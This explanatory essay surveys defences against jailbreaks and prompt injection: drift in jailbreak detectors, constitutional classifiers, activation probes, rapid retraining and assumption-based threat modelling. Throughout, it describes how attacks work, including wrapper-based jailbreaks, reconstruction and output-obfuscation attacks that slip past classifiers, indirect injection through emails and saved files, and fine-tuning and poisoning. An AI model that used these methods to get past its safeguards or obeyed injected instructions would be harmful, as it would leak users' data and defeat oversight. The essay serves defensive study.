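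When a program's proper behaviour is simple enough to write down, a defender does not need to learn it from examples. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* explains that conventional misuse detection requires knowledge of a program's vulnerabilities, which are often subtle and hard to find. A specification instead describes what the program should do. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt wrote specifications for 15 Unix programs that run with administrator rights, and in 1997 described a system that searched the audit records for violations as they happened. This approach can detect attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities, provided the attack makes the program do something its specification forbids.

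A program that lets users change their passwords has to update the password file and perhaps write a log entry, but it never needs to read anybody's mail. A monitor that enforces these limits will raise an alarm the first time the program tries to open a mailbox, whichever flaw the attacker used. It won't raise one when a user changes a password at three in the morning for the first time in ten years, which a statistical profile might well flag. The base rate still matters, but the false alarms now come from errors in the specification, which people can find and correct.

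Somebody has to write these specifications and revise them whenever the programs change. This is feasible for 15 programs with clear duties, but much harder for a web browser, which is supposed to open whatever its user asks for. Even a perfect specification leaves the attacker free to do anything it permits. An intruder who takes over the password program cannot use it to read mail without raising an alarm, but can still change people's passwords.

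## Can AI defences catch attacks they were not built on?

Many AI services use a jailbreak detector, a separate model that reads each prompt and blocks those that look like attacks. Developers train it on jailbreaks that people have already used, so it may get worse as attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

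A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week on its own labels for that week's prompts, with no human correction. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels gave the same result.

Self-labelling works only while next week's jailbreaks resemble this week's closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. It also needs enough human labels to start with. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, slightly more than a detector they never retrained.

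The study covers only human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message and can carry any harmful request. It also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from just 76 texts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten texts a day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and combined each with a different harmful request. A popular text could recur for months, and a detector that had already learned that text would keep recognising it. Real users may well have reused popular jailbreaks in this way, but the repetition makes the detector's task easier.

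Piet and colleagues also tested GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were missing from their data. Among the prompts that produced a harmful answer, the self-trained detector caught only 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks. The detector handled gradual changes in attacks but not a new class of attack, much as Zaro found with network attacks.

### Testing what a prompt does

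Their second method, active monitoring, doesn't need example jailbreaks for training. It relies on a general-purpose jailbreak having two parts, a harmful request and a wrapper that gets the model to answer it, such as an instruction to play a character without rules. If the wrapper is a real jailbreak, it should also work with other harmful requests.

The method starts with prompts that an automatic filter has flagged for drawing a harmful answer from the model. A language model separates each request from its wrapper, the text around it. The system then puts ten other requests into the wrapper, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small open model that would normally refuse them. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. It counts kinds of harm because some long prompts make the model ignore the new request and answer the original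 one again, and these repeated answers should count only once.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1% as the true-positive rate, which was 95.9%.) Active monitoring was worse than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks, but it caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. Most of the other GCG and AutoDAN attacks went undetected because the language model had trouble finding the wrapper in partly nonsensical text.

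Active monitoring starts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so it is better at discovering new jailbreaks than at stopping them the first time they are used. It also depends on the filter recognising that answer, so an attack that makes the model disguise its answer could get past the filter.

### Both methods on a busy service

About one prompt in six in Piet and colleagues' data is a jailbreak. The proportion on a real service is presumably far lower, which makes false alarms more of a problem, as Axelsson's formula shows. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them jailbreaks that would work:

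| | Self-trained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Jailbreaks caught per day | 99.7 | 95.9 |
| False alarms per day | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 9% | About 1% |

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the service only refuses the prompt, the self-trained detector annoys one harmless user in a thousand, which some companies might accept. Analysts could not investigate 10,000 false alarms a day by hand, but they might manage if they could group them by wrapper.

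The low base rate could also undermine self-training. On this service, the detector would label about ten harmless prompts as jailbreaks for every real one, then train on all of these labels the next week as if they were correct. Piet and colleagues didn't test self-training under these conditions.

### Judging the content instead of the disguise

A harmful request can take many forms, but an answer that helps somebody make a chemical weapon has to contain certain information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses this fact by judging what a conversation is about. The defence is based on a "constitution", a written set of rules listing permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid explanations of how to acquire restricted chemicals.

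A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for every category in the rules. Sharma and colleagues then had them translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. If the threat changes, developers can revise the rules and generate new training data.

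In a two-month competition, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks that included 5,681 attempts built from techniques and text transformations they had not used to vary the training data. Some of these jailbreaks were entirely new, and others were designed to get past classifiers. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. This is better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than a score on familiar ones. However, they chose the classifiers' thresholds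 using their own set of jailbreaks, which may have improved the result, and they didn't adapt the attacks to the finished system.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of its classifiers online for a week, which gave people a chance to adapt their attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's post on the research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contestants had an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, to tell them when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

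### Two attacks the classifiers did not cover

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two more general weaknesses that further testing exposed. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request across harmless-looking text, such as the parts of a computer program, and asks the model to put it back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with those of foods. Anyone who has seen the prompt can work out what the answer means, but the output classifier did not have access to the prompt.

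The original design relied on the assumption that a classifier could recognise a harmful answer without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues removed this assumption with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and answer together. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, or about half as many per query.

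The version that Cunningham and colleagues consider ready for production refused 0.05% of real traffic over a month. On the hypothetical service with a million prompts a day, it would refuse 500 prompts a day at that rate. Even if those included all 100 jailbreaks, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on this version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

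One vulnerability is too few to show how much the system improved. At the old system's rate, that many attempts would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers also may not have been the most capable attackers available. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak in an earlier version, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

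These classifiers have made attacks harder, but only where developers have applied them. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI could jailbreak every leading model it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant than less capable ones, and Davies attributes the improvements to companies' engineering effort. A classifier trained on rules about weapons can catch weapons requests that are disguised in many new ways, but it won't catch a kind of harm that the rules don't cover.

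Rules are also harder to write when the same information has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. Tasks such as writing code to exploit a vulnerability fall between these extremes. Security professionals do them every day with their clients' permission. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The prompt may not contain this information, so the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described in network traffic also applies to the classifier. For now, Anthropic blocks most of these tasks for everyone, along with many requests that are probably harmless.

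### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Another way to detect a disguised request is to look inside the model that is processing it. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent information it has extracted from the text so far. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. If the activations represent the meaning of a disguised request, a probe may detect it even when the wording hides it. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

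In Cunningham and colleagues' production system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier. They found that probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so combining one of each stops more attacks than combining two separate classifiers.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The probes did well on the short prompts they were trained on but failed to generalise to much longer ones. A long prompt can contain a harmful passage among thousands of harmless words, and a probe that averages over the whole text may miss it. The researchers therefore designed probes that focus on the most suspicious parts of the text. They also sent the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This combination had a lower error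 rate than either the probe or the language model alone.

These changes helped with long prompts, a difficulty the developers could foresee, but did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has still deployed such probes in Gemini, which is reasonable for a monitor that takes little compute and works alongside other defences.

A probe might also learn the style of its training examples rather than their meaning. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier research in which probes classified more than 98% of familiar prompts correctly but had learned trigger words and typical phrasings, and did not generalise. It also cites a study that tested classifiers on collections of prompts left out of training. The classifiers did 8 to 16 percentage points worse at ranking attacks above harmless prompts than in ordinary tests.

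David and Fomin ran the same kind of test with 13 collections and three open models. They found that probes generalise better if the system adds a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify the prompt, and reads the activations at that point. This improved ranking by up to about four points on average. Asking the model to label the prompt as A or B, without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking whether it was malicious, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the description of what to look for.

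As with Zaro's detectors, good ranking doesn't guarantee good detection. David and Fomin say their probes' detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is in the range of the 43% from an earlier study. Leaving out a collection is also an easier test than leaving out an attack class, because the remaining collections may contain similar attacks.

Researchers have not settled how reliable probes are in new settings. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) lists transfer to other deployed systems as an open question. It studies misuse by users, and leaves open whether a probe would still work if the model itself tried to evade it.

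### Retraining after an attack

If some new attacks will always get through, a developer can try to limit how long each one keeps working. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defence can learn from a single example of a new jailbreak. They gave the defender one successful attack from each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and trained a detector on these imitations and harmless prompts.

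The best detector reduced the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. In one case, the examples used a simple letter-shifting cipher or numerical character codes, and the variant used Morse code. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds together still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when the detector had the full set.

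Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, which are essentially signatures. After one example per strategy, these rules blocked the original strategies well, but their effectiveness fell much more on the variants than the trained detector's did. The variants closely resembled the examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method would block a new class of attack without an example of it.

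Rapid retraining also requires the developer to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume the developer can do this after a jailbreak succeeds, but they point out that this may be too late if a single answer can do serious damage. The method suits harms that need many exchanges with the model, because the developer may be able to intervene before the attacker has finished.

The release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 gave a public example. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Access resumed on July 1.

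Anthropic took under three weeks, while Snort users often waited months for a signature, but Anthropic had the unusual advantage that nobody could use the model in the meantime. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies to one reported technique, so it shows that Anthropic fixed that problem but gives little evidence of how the classifier would handle a new technique.

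People disagree about how serious the original failure was. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats it as a failure of the guardrails meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replies that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique got the model to do only low-risk tasks that the classifiers block as a precaution. If so, the bypass did little harm, but the classifiers still failed to block something they were set to block.

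### Are new jailbreaks made of old parts?

Rapid retraining and rule-trained classifiers both use known jailbreak techniques to generate training data. This should work well if most new jailbreaks recombine old techniques, and there is good evidence that many do. The most successful contestants in Anthropic's challenge used ciphers, role-play, substitute words and prompt injection, all of which were familiar by 2025. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences without finding a completely new strategy. Combinations of known techniques still defeat some leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

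Knowing the parts does not necessarily make the combinations manageable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, model jailbreaking as a game in which the attacker hides a harmful goal behind a combination of skills, such as metaphor or role-play. The defender has a limited budget to spread over the possible combinations, and the attacker chooses whichever is least defended. In the simplest case, there is one harmful goal and N combinations, and the defender can afford to block c of them completely. The defender does best by spreading the effort evenly, which blocks each combination a share c/N of the time. The attacker's success rate is then:

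1 − c/N

Suppose there are 20 attack techniques and a defender can block at most 19 combinations of them. An attacker who uses one technique at a time succeeds 5% of the time. The success rate rises to 90% with pairs, of which there are 190, and to more than 98% with triples, of which there are 1,140.

This result assumes that learning to block one combination doesn't help with any other. Wu and colleagues call this the conservative case, and their general model allows defences against one combination to carry over to others. The disagreement about predictability is largely about how much defences carry over. Peng and colleagues' detector carried over well to variants, some of which added an encoding to a familiar method. But the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had not learned enough from known attacks to stop carefully adapted versions of them.

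Combining techniques also has a drawback for the attacker, since a model that has to decode a request and disguise its answer may reason less well. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. This limits how many techniques an attacker can usefully combine, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better-designed one might reduce accuracy less.

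The claim that new jailbreaks recombine old ones is also easier to defend in hindsight. Wu and colleagues define a skill as the ability to perform a task effectively, which covers almost anything a model can do. Under that definition, nearly every jailbreak is a combination of skills, but a developer could not have listed the relevant skills beforehand. The claim helps a defender only if such a list was complete before the new attack appeared.

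Any such list would have missed some attack classes. A list of the persuasive tricks in use in early 2023 would not have included GCG's strings of odd characters, and a detector that Piet and colleagues trained on human-written jailbreaks missed most GCG attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking became practical only when models could read very long prompts. Indirect prompt injection required models that read other people's documents, and attackers had no reason to hide an answer from an output classifier until developers installed one. Each new class depended on a change in what attackers could do with the system or in how its developers defended it. Developers could not have predicted the exact attack from a list of old techniques, but they knew when they were giving a model longer inputs, access to outside data or a new filter.

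## How can a threat model cover attacks nobody has described?

A developer who can't predict the next attack can still say what an attacker would want, which parts of the system a stranger can reach, and what has to be true for the system to be safe. Unlike a list of techniques, a threat model made of these statements applies to any technique, including ones nobody has invented yet.

For example, the threat model "the attacker hides instructions in white text at the bottom of an email" describes a single technique, so a developer can address it by deleting white text. The threat model "anyone can send the user an email with any content, and must not be able to make the assistant forward a file" doesn't specify a technique, so deleting white text addresses only a small part of it.

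*DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of layered defences against prompt injection, takes the second approach. Its threat model treats the developer's standing instructions and the user's request as trusted, and all external content as untrusted. The attacker's goal is any unauthorised outcome, such as disclosing private data or changing the recipient of a bank transfer. In some tests, the attacker also knows which defences are running and in what order.

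*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. An attacker may be positioned as an outsider who can only plant content, a user with limited rights, or someone who can tamper with the model or its tools before they reach the developer. These four dimensions leave out budget, which Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) address in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* with questions such as how many malicious users there are, how much computing power they have, and whether they can keep querying the model to look for weaknesses.

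Even if a threat model allows any technique, its definition of success can rule some out. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the attacker may switch languages, spread an attack over several turns and react to refusals, but succeeds only if the exact secret appears in the model's answer. A model that spelled the secret backwards would reveal it and still pass. Exact matching makes the test easy to score, but a threat model should count an attack as successful if the attacker learns the secret in any form.

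### How cryptographers define security

For decades, cryptographers have modelled threats without specifying the attacker's technique. In *Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2005) argues that defences against specific attacks are not enough, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will try something the designer did not envision. Goldreich considers assumptions about the adversary justified only if they concern computing ability. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker also knows the design, so the defender can rely only on a secret key and the limits of the attacker's computing power.

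Digital signatures are a good example. The owner of a signature scheme signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. In the standard definition of security, the attacker has the public key and may ask for valid signatures on any messages they like. They win if they can then produce a valid signature on any other message. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker A within the computing limit,

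Pr[A wins] ≤ ε(n)

Here n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. Usually, A's running time may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. The probability ε(n) must be negligible, meaning it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by every polynomial in n, including 1/n and 1/n². Repeating the attack a feasible number of times therefore hardly helps.

This definition limits the success of the best possible attack, which the first section called M, without specifying how A works. The designer also doesn't have to list which forged messages would do harm, because forging even a meaningless message counts as a successful attack. Goldreich considers listing every undesired situation infeasible and error-prone. The alternative is to describe an ideal version of the system and require the real one to behave like it.

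Cryptographers can't check every attacker individually, so they try to prove that anyone who could break a system's security, as they have defined it, could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. If that belief is correct, the proof rules out every attack within the definition, known or unknown.

No comparable proof exists for a language model that reads email. Even defining security is harder, because no exact test can identify a message that the user would not have wanted to send. Developers can still state their security claims in the same form. Nasr and colleagues do this by distinguishing attackers who can see the model's internals, those who see only its output scores, and those who see only its answers. A claim of security against one of these groups covers every technique available to that group, although testers can only search for counterexamples.

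### From unacceptable outcomes to attacks

A developer can build such a threat model in five steps:

1. List what needs protection and which outcomes are unacceptable.
2. Draw every path by which untrusted content can reach the model.
3. Record everything the system is able to do.
4. Write down each assumption that has to hold for the system to be safe.
5. Negate each assumption in turn and ask what attack would follow.

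Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, starts in much the same way. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from possible impacts rather than attack strategies, then working backwards to how an adversary could cause those impacts. The team also matches its techniques to MITRE's catalogues where possible, but it doesn't use the catalogues to decide where to start.

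Suppose a company is building an assistant that reads a user's email, searches their files and sends messages. The obvious unacceptable outcomes are a stranger obtaining a private file, or a message going out in the user's name without their approval. Less obviously, the assistant might give the user a false summary of a contract, or leave an urgent warning out of the day's digest. An attacker could cause either of these last two failures without making the assistant send anything, so a team that thought only about stolen data would probably overlook them.

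The drawing of paths includes the text of incoming emails, subject lines, senders' names, attachments, calendar invitations and file names. It also includes shared files, which other people may be able to edit, and any notes the assistant keeps between sessions, which can bring back text from an old email. Labeling an input only as "email" would leave out its format, which can change how a model responds. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that usually refused to generate illegal content when asked in text but often complied when they placed the instructions on an image.

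The record of what the system can do should include side effects. If the assistant's summary displays an image from a stranger's server, the image's address can carry private data to that server, even though the assistant has not used its permission to send messages. The record should also include the model's own abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to read base64, a way of encoding text, so testing it with base64 attacks would waste effort. If the company switches to a larger model that can read base64, those attacks become relevant even if nothing else in the product changes.

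Assumptions are the hardest part to write down because they often seem too obvious to mention. For each arrow in the drawing, the team can ask why content arriving that way should be safe. It can also look at what its tests hold fixed. *DefenseComposer*, for example, keeps the model, the agent's code and its tools unchanged. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, leaves out attackers who can access the training data, fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of their own) or write the beginning of its answer. This keeps the survey focused on jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour, but a company that lets its customers fine-tune the model cannot leave out attackers who fine-tune it.

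For the email assistant, the last two steps might produce this table:

| Assumption | Negation | Attack class to test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user gives instructions | The model may obey text in an email | Indirect prompt injection |
| The user's own files are trustworthy | A stranger wrote or edited some of them | Instructions planted in shared or saved files |
| A harmful instruction fits in one message | Several harmless-looking messages combine into one | Attacks split over emails or turns |
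| The filter reads everything the model reads | The model can read things the filter can't | Instructions in images, encodings or hidden text |
| Data leaves only through sent messages | Data can leave another way | Leaks through links, images or searches |
| Known contacts are safe recipients | An attacker controls a contact's account | Leaks to apparently approved addresses |
| Each session starts afresh | Text from one session affects later ones | Instructions stored in the assistant's notes |
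| The model behaves as it did in testing | Somebody changed its weights or training data | Fine-tuning attacks and poisoning |
| Finding an attack takes too much skilled work | A program can do the work cheaply | Automated attacks against this assistant |

The second row shows how the procedure can expose an attack that an ordinary test would miss. The company might label emails as untrusted and files as trusted. If a stranger sends an attachment and the user saves it, later searches return the stranger's text as one of the user's own files. A test suite that places malicious instructions only in emails would not cover this attack, however many wordings of the instructions it included.

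Each negation identifies a class of attacks to look for, but a skilled tester still has to find one that works. The company also has to decide which rows deserve the most effort. Wang and colleagues' questions about motive and access help with that decision, since far more people can send an email than can alter the model's weights.

Some attacks break two assumptions at once. A malicious instruction in a saved file might send data to a contact whose account the attacker has taken over, and testing either weakness alone might not reveal the problem. The nine assumptions in the table make 36 pairs, few enough to discuss, though perhaps too many to test thoroughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a real attack that needed several steps. They used prompt injections in a less common language to find a system's internal functions, used another injection to generate a script that called those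 functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data.

### STRIDE, attack trees and hazard analysis

Engineers already have several systematic methods for thinking about threats. One is STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. It covers six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized rights). Engineers go through each part of the system and ask which of the six could happen there.

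The repudiation category prompts a question about the email assistant that the table missed. If the assistant sends messages in the user's name, can anyone tell afterwards whether the user or the assistant wrote a particular one? STRIDE helps prompt such questions because it lists effects rather than techniques. Indirect prompt injection also fits as spoofing or elevation of privilege, but an engineer who thinks of an email as only data could consider both categories without asking whether the model might obey instructions in it. STRIDE also has no natural place for jailbreaks in which an authorised user gets harmful information that the developer wanted the model to withhold.

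An attack tree, a method the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, starts with the attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps the attacker must complete together. If each step has an estimated cost, the costs of steps that must be completed together are added up, and the attacker will choose the cheapest alternative.

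Suppose guessing the user's password to steal a private file would cost an attacker $1,000. Hijacking the assistant takes three steps: getting text to it ($10), finding wording that it obeys ($300), and getting the file out ($90). The cost of the goal in the tree is that of the cheaper attack, $400. If the company blocks every way to get the file out through the assistant, the cost rises to $1,000, even if the company hasn't solved prompt injection. Attack trees can therefore help a company decide what to fix.

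An attack tree includes only the branches people have thought of. If a former employee can open the shared folder for $50, but the company forgot that branch, its tree will still show $1,000. Even if the estimate for every step is perfect, the total is an upper limit on what the attacker has to spend, because a forgotten branch can only lower the cost of the attack. Negating assumptions is one way to look for missing branches.

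Hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering, does not need an attacker. In one version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers start from the losses they want to prevent and diagram which parts of the system control which others. They then ask how each action could cause harm if it were missing, wrongly taken, badly timed, or continued for too long. Analyzing the action "send a message" might reveal that two assistants could answer each other's automatic replies all night, even though each is working as designed. Bullwinkel and colleagues' framework also includes ordinary users who run into failures by accident.

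Traditional hazard analysis can underestimate the risk from attackers because it often estimates how frequently parts fail by chance. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. An attacker who finds an input that defeats both can make them fail together every time. System-Theoretic Process Analysis doesn't depend on such probabilities, but it doesn't determine how capable an attacker must be to cause a given failure.

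STRIDE and hazard analysis can help find unacceptable outcomes at the start of the procedure, and an attack tree can help choose among the attack classes produced at the end.

### Would it have predicted earlier attacks?

Four well-known attack classes provide a rough check. Indirect prompt injection broke the assumption that only the developer and the user give the model instructions. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in February 2023, the month Microsoft released Bing Chat. Bullwinkel and colleagues date the shift to applications that connect language models to outside data and tools from that release. Developers already had good reason to question the assumption, because web programmers had known since the late 1990s that text typed into a form could run as a database command if a program did not keep commands and data apart.

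Multi-turn jailbreaks disproved the assumption that a defence can judge each message separately. These attacks were also easy to foresee, since chatbots were built for conversation and the organisers of DARPA's 1999 test had already spread network attacks over several sessions to avoid detection. Yet Wang and colleagues observe that much research on attacking chatbots focuses on finding a single message that works, and that models trained to resist such messages remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over longer conversations. They expect features such as memory to create further weaknesses that single-message tests cannot reveal.

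Fine-tuning attacks broke the assumption that a model keeps its developer's safety training. For a model that anyone can download, this assumption was doubtful from the day of release, because users can train their own copies further. Meta still tested its downloadable Llama 2 models mainly by prompting them. Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker with a model's weights should be assumed able to fine-tune it, and that a few rounds of training are generally enough to break its safeguards. Developers could easily have written down the assumption, but they might not have guessed how little training would break it.

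Training-data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples for a model to learn from, breaks the assumption that attackers can't influence the training data. Any developer who trains on public web pages uses text that strangers wrote. Network defenders already knew of a similar problem with anomaly detectors trained on contaminated traffic. But a developer who wrote down the assumption would still not have known how many pages an attacker had to plant, and one who guessed millions could reasonably have given the problem low priority.

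By this count, the procedure could have pointed to all four classes, but hindsight makes the result look better than it is. In the check, attacks that had worked were traced back to the assumptions they broke, and someone who already knows the attack can nearly always find such an assumption. A team working in 2022 might have listed a hundred assumptions, including these four and many that never caused trouble, and would still have had to decide which to test first.

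Vague assumptions make hindsight bias worse. If a team writes that "the model understands what the user wants", almost any later attack will seem to contradict that assumption, but negating it beforehand doesn't suggest any particular test. An assumption is useful only if it is specific enough for a tester to try to break it.

A fairer check would have several teams write their lists for a new product and seal them. After a year or two, someone could count how many new attack classes broke a specific assumption on a list, and measure how much effort the teams spent on assumptions that held. The results would also show whether teams that negate assumptions do better than teams that only brainstorm.

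### Testing with unrealistically strong attackers

Even a careful list of attacks will have gaps. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose testing language models against attackers more powerful than any real one is likely to be, in the hope that a model that withstands them will also withstand weaker attacks nobody has thought of. Structural engineers leave a similar margin when they design a building to carry more weight than they expect, because they can't foresee every load.

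One kind of strong attacker changes the model's activations as it processes text. Another changes the model's weights by fine-tuning it on a few examples. A user who can only send messages can't do either directly.

The reasoning behind the margin is simple. Let T⁺ be a larger set of attacks that contains all of T, the attacks available to a realistic attacker, together with these manipulations. The best attack in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one:

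M(T) ≤ M(T⁺)

If nothing in T⁺ succeeds often, nothing in T does either, including prompts that nobody has written yet. Searching for strong attacks on activations may also be easier than searching for prompts, because a program can adjust activations smoothly in whichever direction does the most damage. A prompt consists of separate words, and changing one can have unpredictable effects.

But such a test may measure the wrong thing. If the attacker can fine-tune freely, almost every current model will fail, so the test can't distinguish a well-defended model from a poorly defended one. Testers therefore have to limit the size of the manipulation. However, the inequality holds only if T⁺ contains T, and a strange prompt may change the activations by more than the limit allows. A model could then pass the test and still fail against that prompt. A model could also fail the test only because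 a manipulation put it into a state that no prompt could produce.

Cryptographers have long used unrealistic attackers in this way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher has at least ten. The attacker may choose 2¹⁰⁵ messages and see each one encrypted, which is far beyond anything possible in practice. Results like this are useful because they let cryptographers measure the safety margin in rounds. If the best attack reaches seven rounds out of ten, the margin is three, and cryptographers can track whether it shrinks.

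Language models have no such unit, and nobody knows how many steps of fine-tuning correspond to an hour of skilled prompt writing. Researchers could look for a relationship by testing many models with strong attackers and checking whether the models that did best were also the most resistant to prompts people discovered later. Unless they find one, a good result against a strong attacker is encouraging, but a bad result is little evidence about the security of a model that outsiders can reach only through messages.

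There are also practical reasons to spend the effort on realistic attackers instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that simple techniques often work as well as attacks that use a model's gradients, and sometimes better. Wang and colleagues want tests of closed models to assume a limited number of queries, since the developer can ban users or patch the model. They accept, however, that developers may learn something from attacks with full access. A strong attack on the model can also miss weaknesses elsewhere in the system. For example, changing the email assistant's activations would not reveal that it treats saved attachments as trusted files.

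### When an assumption expires

An assumption may be reasonable when a team writes it down and false two years later, particularly if it concerns how much work an attack requires. This happened to HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. Its designers entered it in NIST's competition for new signature standards in June 2023. It passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was one of nine schemes to reach the third round in May 2026.

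In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK. Finding it took about 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The model worked mostly on its own, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

HAWK's public and secret keys are two descriptions of the same lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is the more convenient description, and the public key is meant to hide it. The model found a previously unexploited symmetry, a way of mapping the grid onto itself, that helps an attacker get from the public key to the secret one. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that this reduces the work of recovering a key for HAWK-512, one of the proposed versions, from 2¹⁵⁰ elementary operations to at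 most 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. The attack remains impractical against HAWK-512, but it recovered a secret key for HAWK-256, a small version, in a few hours on one server.

Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's key strength, because the designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security. According to the HAWK team's website, doubling the parameters would have made the scheme uncompetitive, and the team withdrew it the day after the announcement.

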